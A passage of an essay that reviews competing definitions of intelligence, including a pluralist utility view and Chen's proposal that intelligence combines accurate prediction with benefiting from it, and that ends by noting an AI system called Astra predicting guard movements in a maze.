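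Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard acknowledge an awkward consequence of pluralism: if success in its own surroundings is enough to make a creature intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. On the utility view, we can still ask whether one ant finds its nest more reliably than another, or than an ant walking at random, without comparing ants with elephants. They place qualified claims like this, that one creature is more intelligent than another at a particular task, between the two positions.

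In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) still hopes for one definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI. He judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. They should be close to the ordinary meaning of the word, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but far from the ordinary meaning. Chen proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. He includes the second ability because most people don't consider a weather forecasting system intelligent, however good its forecasts are.

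The second part again requires a choice of values. Chen admits that whether something counts as a benefit depends partly on the observer. An animal that licks its wound looks intelligent to someone who thinks licking helps the wound heal, and foolish to someone who thinks it causes infection. A vet could settle that disagreement because it is about facts, but no factual test could settle how much a quick recovery is worth compared with a painless one. With two parts, one system can also predict better while another benefits more, and which ranks higher then depends on how much each part counts.

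Chen's January 2026 assessment of AI is already out of date. He wrote that current systems were good at quick, reactive predictions but lacked the slower kind, which involves imagining possible outcomes and revising them as new information arrives. By September, Astra was writing programs to predict how guards would move through a maze and checking those predictions against what it saw.
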